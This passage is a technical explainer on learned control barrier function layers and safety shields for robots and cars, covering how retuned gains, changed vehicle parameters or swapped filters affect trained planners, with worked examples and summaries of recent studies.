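If engineers raise the following time from 1.8 to 2.5 seconds while the car is 40 metres behind its leader, the required gap jumps to 50 metres and b falls to −10. With the gain still at 0.8, the layer commands braking at 5.2 m/s², which passengers will notice. The theorem guarantees only that a car inside the safe set stays there, and this car starts outside the new one. If the brakes can supply this deceleration, the shortfall in the gap still shrinks by at least half every 0.9 seconds. Raising the following time to 2 seconds instead would put the car exactly on the limit and require braking at 2.5 m/s². Engineers can avoid such jolts by raising the following time gradually or before the journey starts.

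The first BarrierNet study included a test of this kind with a simulated wheeled robot. Xiao and colleagues trained all their networks with an obstacle 6 metres in radius, then enlarged the obstacle for testing. BarrierNet and the fixed CBF filter both kept the robot clear of it. The plain network drove the same path whatever the obstacle's size, so it collided. The commands from both barrier methods deviated from the expert's, but BarrierNet's path stayed closer to the expert's than the fixed filter's did.

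The networks received the robot's state and destination as inputs, but nothing about the obstacle. The obstacle's new, larger radius entered only through the constraint in the layer, so for a given state, BarrierNet's network produced the same proposal and gains as before. The test is therefore good evidence that a barrier layer can enforce a constraint absent from training, provided someone gives it the correct radius.

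The test is much weaker evidence about the planner. Xiao and colleagues plotted the executed commands but not the proposals, which may have pointed around the old obstacle or straight through it. The executed commands differed from the expert's, but this is not necessarily a fault, because the expert had driven around a smaller obstacle. Judging the quality of the detours would require the expert's path around the larger one. The test also only made the constraint stricter. With a smaller obstacle, a planner that had learned the 6-metre detour would tend to keep driving it, while one that relied on the layer would cut in closer.

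### Gains that the network chooses

The retuned car above had a single number for its gain, whereas BarrierNet's network outputs gains that vary with the scene, so engineers have no single setting to adjust. In the car-following example, the network had to output a gain of 0.8 at a gap of 40 metres and 0.5 at 46 metres to copy an expert who braked in one case and coasted in the other. The table shows what several simple adjustments would do if the planner proposed +1 m/s² in both situations.

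| Adjustment | Command at 40 m | Command at 46 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 m/s² | 0 |
| Halve every gain | −1.89 m/s² | −1.39 m/s² |
| Cap the gains at 0.6 | −1.44 m/s² | 0 |
| Fix the gain at 0.5 | −1.67 m/s² | 0 |
| Fix the gain at 0.8 | −1 m/s² | +1 m/s² |

Halving the gains adds more braking at 46 metres, where the car has more room, than at 40. The cap affects only one of the two situations. No fixed gain reproduces both of the expert's commands, because the scene-dependent gains contain part of what the network learned about driving. If the planner itself had proposed −1 and 0, any fixed gain of 0.8 or more would have reproduced both.

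Designers can instead bound the gains before training. Vo (2026), in *Learned Control Barrier Function For Reactive Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained a network on human demonstrations to steer a small wheeled robot through cluttered rooms. The network outputs commands and a barrier gain, which Vo restricts to between 0.1 and 10. For the car at 40 metres, that range would allow acceleration limits from −2.6 to +19 m/s², so the bounds would exclude very little. A range from 0.5 to 1 would keep the limit between −1.67 and −0.56 m/s². With a narrower range, the planner must supply more of the expert's behaviour through its proposals.

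Vo's network also sets an offset between 0.1 and 0.5 metres, which moves the point on the robot from which the layer checks the distance to obstacles. The protected radius has to grow with the offset. If an obstacle's centre lies 1 metre straight ahead and the radii of the robot and obstacle add up to 0.5 metres, the barrier function is positive with the smallest offset and its required radius, but negative with the largest offset and its required radius. The network can therefore take a stationary robot from inside the safe set to outside it by changing the offset, and bounds on the offset alone do not prevent this. Vo also lets the constraint be violated for a penalty, which keeps the optimization solvable but weakens the safety guarantee.

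For constraints that need two gains, the exact condition also contains the first gain's rate of change, multiplied by the spare distance. Xiao and colleagues set this term to zero in their robot tests because a computer solves the QP at discrete times. If the first gain falls by 0.1 per second while the car has 30 metres to spare, a layer without this term allows 3 m/s² too much acceleration. Xiao and colleagues suggest smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which prevent jumps in the gains but don't restore the missing term.

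Retraining after every change avoids adjusting the gains by hand, but the expert's labels must fit the new constraint. Under the 2.5-second rule, the car at 40 metres must brake at 2 + 4p m/s² or harder, where p is the gain, but the old label is 1 m/s². Retraining on the old data can reduce this error only by pushing the gain towards zero, which makes the system restore the gap more slowly. At zero, the layer only keeps the missing distance from growing.

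Retraining behind a stricter layer can also fail outright. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried three values of a barrier parameter on a simulated walking robot. At the strictest, the QP overrode the planner in 85 per cent of steps, and the planner never learned to walk well. Some episodes were short and cautious, and others ended in catastrophic failure. Early in training, all three settings looked safe because the robot was not yet moving fast. The filter was generally a poor fit for this robot, and barrier values stayed far below zero throughout training, so a well-modelled car may fare better. Still, the experiment is a reason not to judge a new setting by early training results.

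### A new vehicle

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, separated the effect of an outdated layer from that of an outdated planner. They used reinforcement learning to train a simple simulated vehicle to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Their safety layer, which they call a shield, keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance

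mv²/(2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. In training, m was 1 and F was 2, so at a speed of 2 the shield demanded a distance of 1. If F drops to 1, the vehicle needs a distance of 2, but the old shield still demands 1.

The researchers varied the braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the vehicle's mass from 0.4 to 1.6. They ran five trained planners for 100 episodes at each setting, first with the original shield. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle heavier than the shield assumed. When the researchers entered the new values in the shield without changing the planners, the collisions disappeared at every setting.

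The correct shield sometimes made the task harder. With weak brakes, it intervened more often because it had to allow for longer braking distances. With strong brakes, it gave the planner more freedom, and the vehicle reached the goal more often. Stolz and colleagues then trained the planners for another 200,000 steps with the new shield, or trained new ones from scratch for two million. Both remedies helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before but made little difference in many other settings.

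This fits the earlier expectation that a planner that leaves safety to the layer may transfer fairly well. But the task left room for error, and Stolz and colleagues expect larger losses in more complex systems and in controllers that work closer to their limits. ChassisOptNet works closer to its limits, and it also drove on unusually slippery roads.

They also found that the number of interventions is a poor warning sign. With a lighter vehicle or a stronger engine, the shield intervened more often while the reward stayed about the same or rose. A manufacturer that monitored only interventions could needlessly retrain a planner that was doing well.

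Engineers may not know that a vehicle has changed, for example when its brakes wear. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested planners on simulated robots whose physical parameters lay outside the training range. Its shield predicts the next state and blocks actions that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. The shield usually remained stable, which the study attributes to this logic holding under any parameters. But the logic protects a vehicle only as far as the predictions are right, as the collisions under Stolz and colleagues' old shield show.

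### A different layer, and the case for keeping the same one

*Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, argues that training and deployment must use the same filter. Its planners receive no model of the filter and no penalty for corrections. They learn only from what happens after the filter has acted, so they learn to do well with that filter's corrections. The study proves that if two competing robots have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy, the commands those same filters output are also the best safe responses to each other.

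The experiments used a game in which four-legged robots try to cross a line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. *Turning Safety into Competence* compared planners trained with the filter to planners trained without it by four other methods, then added the filter to those four. The table gives the percentage of games won in simulation, first when both robots had the same task and then when one attacked and the other defended.

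| Training | Same task, no filter | Same task, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |

The planners trained and tested with the filter won 76.5 and 77.5 per cent of the time. Adding the filter to planners trained without it made them safer in seven of the eight cases. It barely improved their results in the first game, and in the second, the win rates of three of the four fell by 10 to 22 percentage points. According to the study, these planners kept proposing unsafe actions, and the frequent corrections disrupted their play.

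That is good evidence against adding a filter to a planner trained without one, but it does not test replacing one filter with another, because every filtered robot used the same filter. Testing replacement would require training planners behind two different filters and then swapping the filters. If both planners then performed much worse, that would directly support the same-filter rule, but if neither did, the advantage would come from training behind a filter of some kind.

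In theory, two perfect filters differ only in what they substitute for unsafe commands, so swapping one for the other should affect only a planner that relies on corrections. Suppose engineers replace the trained car's barrier layer with one that applies the same limit of −1 m/s² but brakes fully whenever a command violates it. The planner that proposes +1 m/s² now triggers full braking, while the planner that proposes −1 m/s² drives as before. But an error of 0.05 m/s² in the wrong direction would make the second planner trigger full braking too. So a planner's proposals would need to be safe on average and also leave some margin inside the limit.

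Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of planners, as long as the vehicle's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. A new vehicle or a new rule requires a new filter, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the old planner is optimal behind it. Removing the layer altogether is the extreme mismatch, and the planner that Yang and colleagues trained with only a filter did badly without it.

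A replacement layer can keep the car safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a CBF filter can add resting points short of the goal, or make a system circle endlessly, even when the controller alone would have reached it. The single BarrierNet that stopped behind a parked car may be an example. Chen and colleagues optimized a controller and its filter together, which removed some of these resting points in simulated obstacle avoidance without giving up safety. Their method covers linear systems with linear controllers. The improvement also depends on using that controller and filter together, so a later change to the filter alone could bring the resting points back.

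### Preparing the planner for a layer that changes

A planner that is still learning can adjust to a new layer. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) replaced the shield every 1,000 episodes as they learned more about the risks in five small simulated tasks. In three of the tasks, reward dropped after an update because, they write, the agent "effectively experiences a different environment", but it recovered as training continued. Replacing the shield every 250 episodes instead had mixed effects on final reward, which fell from 5.3 to −10.7 in one task and rose from 57 to 79 in another.

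Their agent had an advantage over most driving planners because it estimated the value of every action. When a new shield blocked its first choice, it could take the best remaining action. A planner that outputs a single acceleration provides no alternative, so the layer picks the substitute. In *FAITH*, the task policy also outputs a single command, but it learns at the same time as the filter and has to adapt as the filter changes. This trains the policy to keep up with changes during learning, but not to handle a sudden change afterwards.

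Designers can also give the planner the safety layer's current parameters as inputs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) does this with the shield's current parameter bounds and trains the agent across a family of environments. One of its examples is a train controller that must adapt quickly to tracks with different slopes. A car's planner could likewise take the following time, barrier gain and vehicle mass as inputs, all varied during training. These inputs would help only if the training signal reached the planner's proposals, which a loss on the executed command alone does not ensure.

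*Intervention-Robust VLA* proposes training on more varied demonstrations of the same task rather than trying to match any one filter. The situations a filtered robot will meet depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings together, so collecting training data that match them exactly is generally infeasible, according to the paper. The paper proves that mixing in any share of new demonstrations brings the training data closer to what the robot will meet, if the new demonstrations resemble filtered driving more closely than the old ones do. Whether they do still depends on the filter. For a car whose following time may later rise to 2.5 seconds, the useful demonstrations are those with long gaps and those in which the driver falls back from a gap that has become too short.
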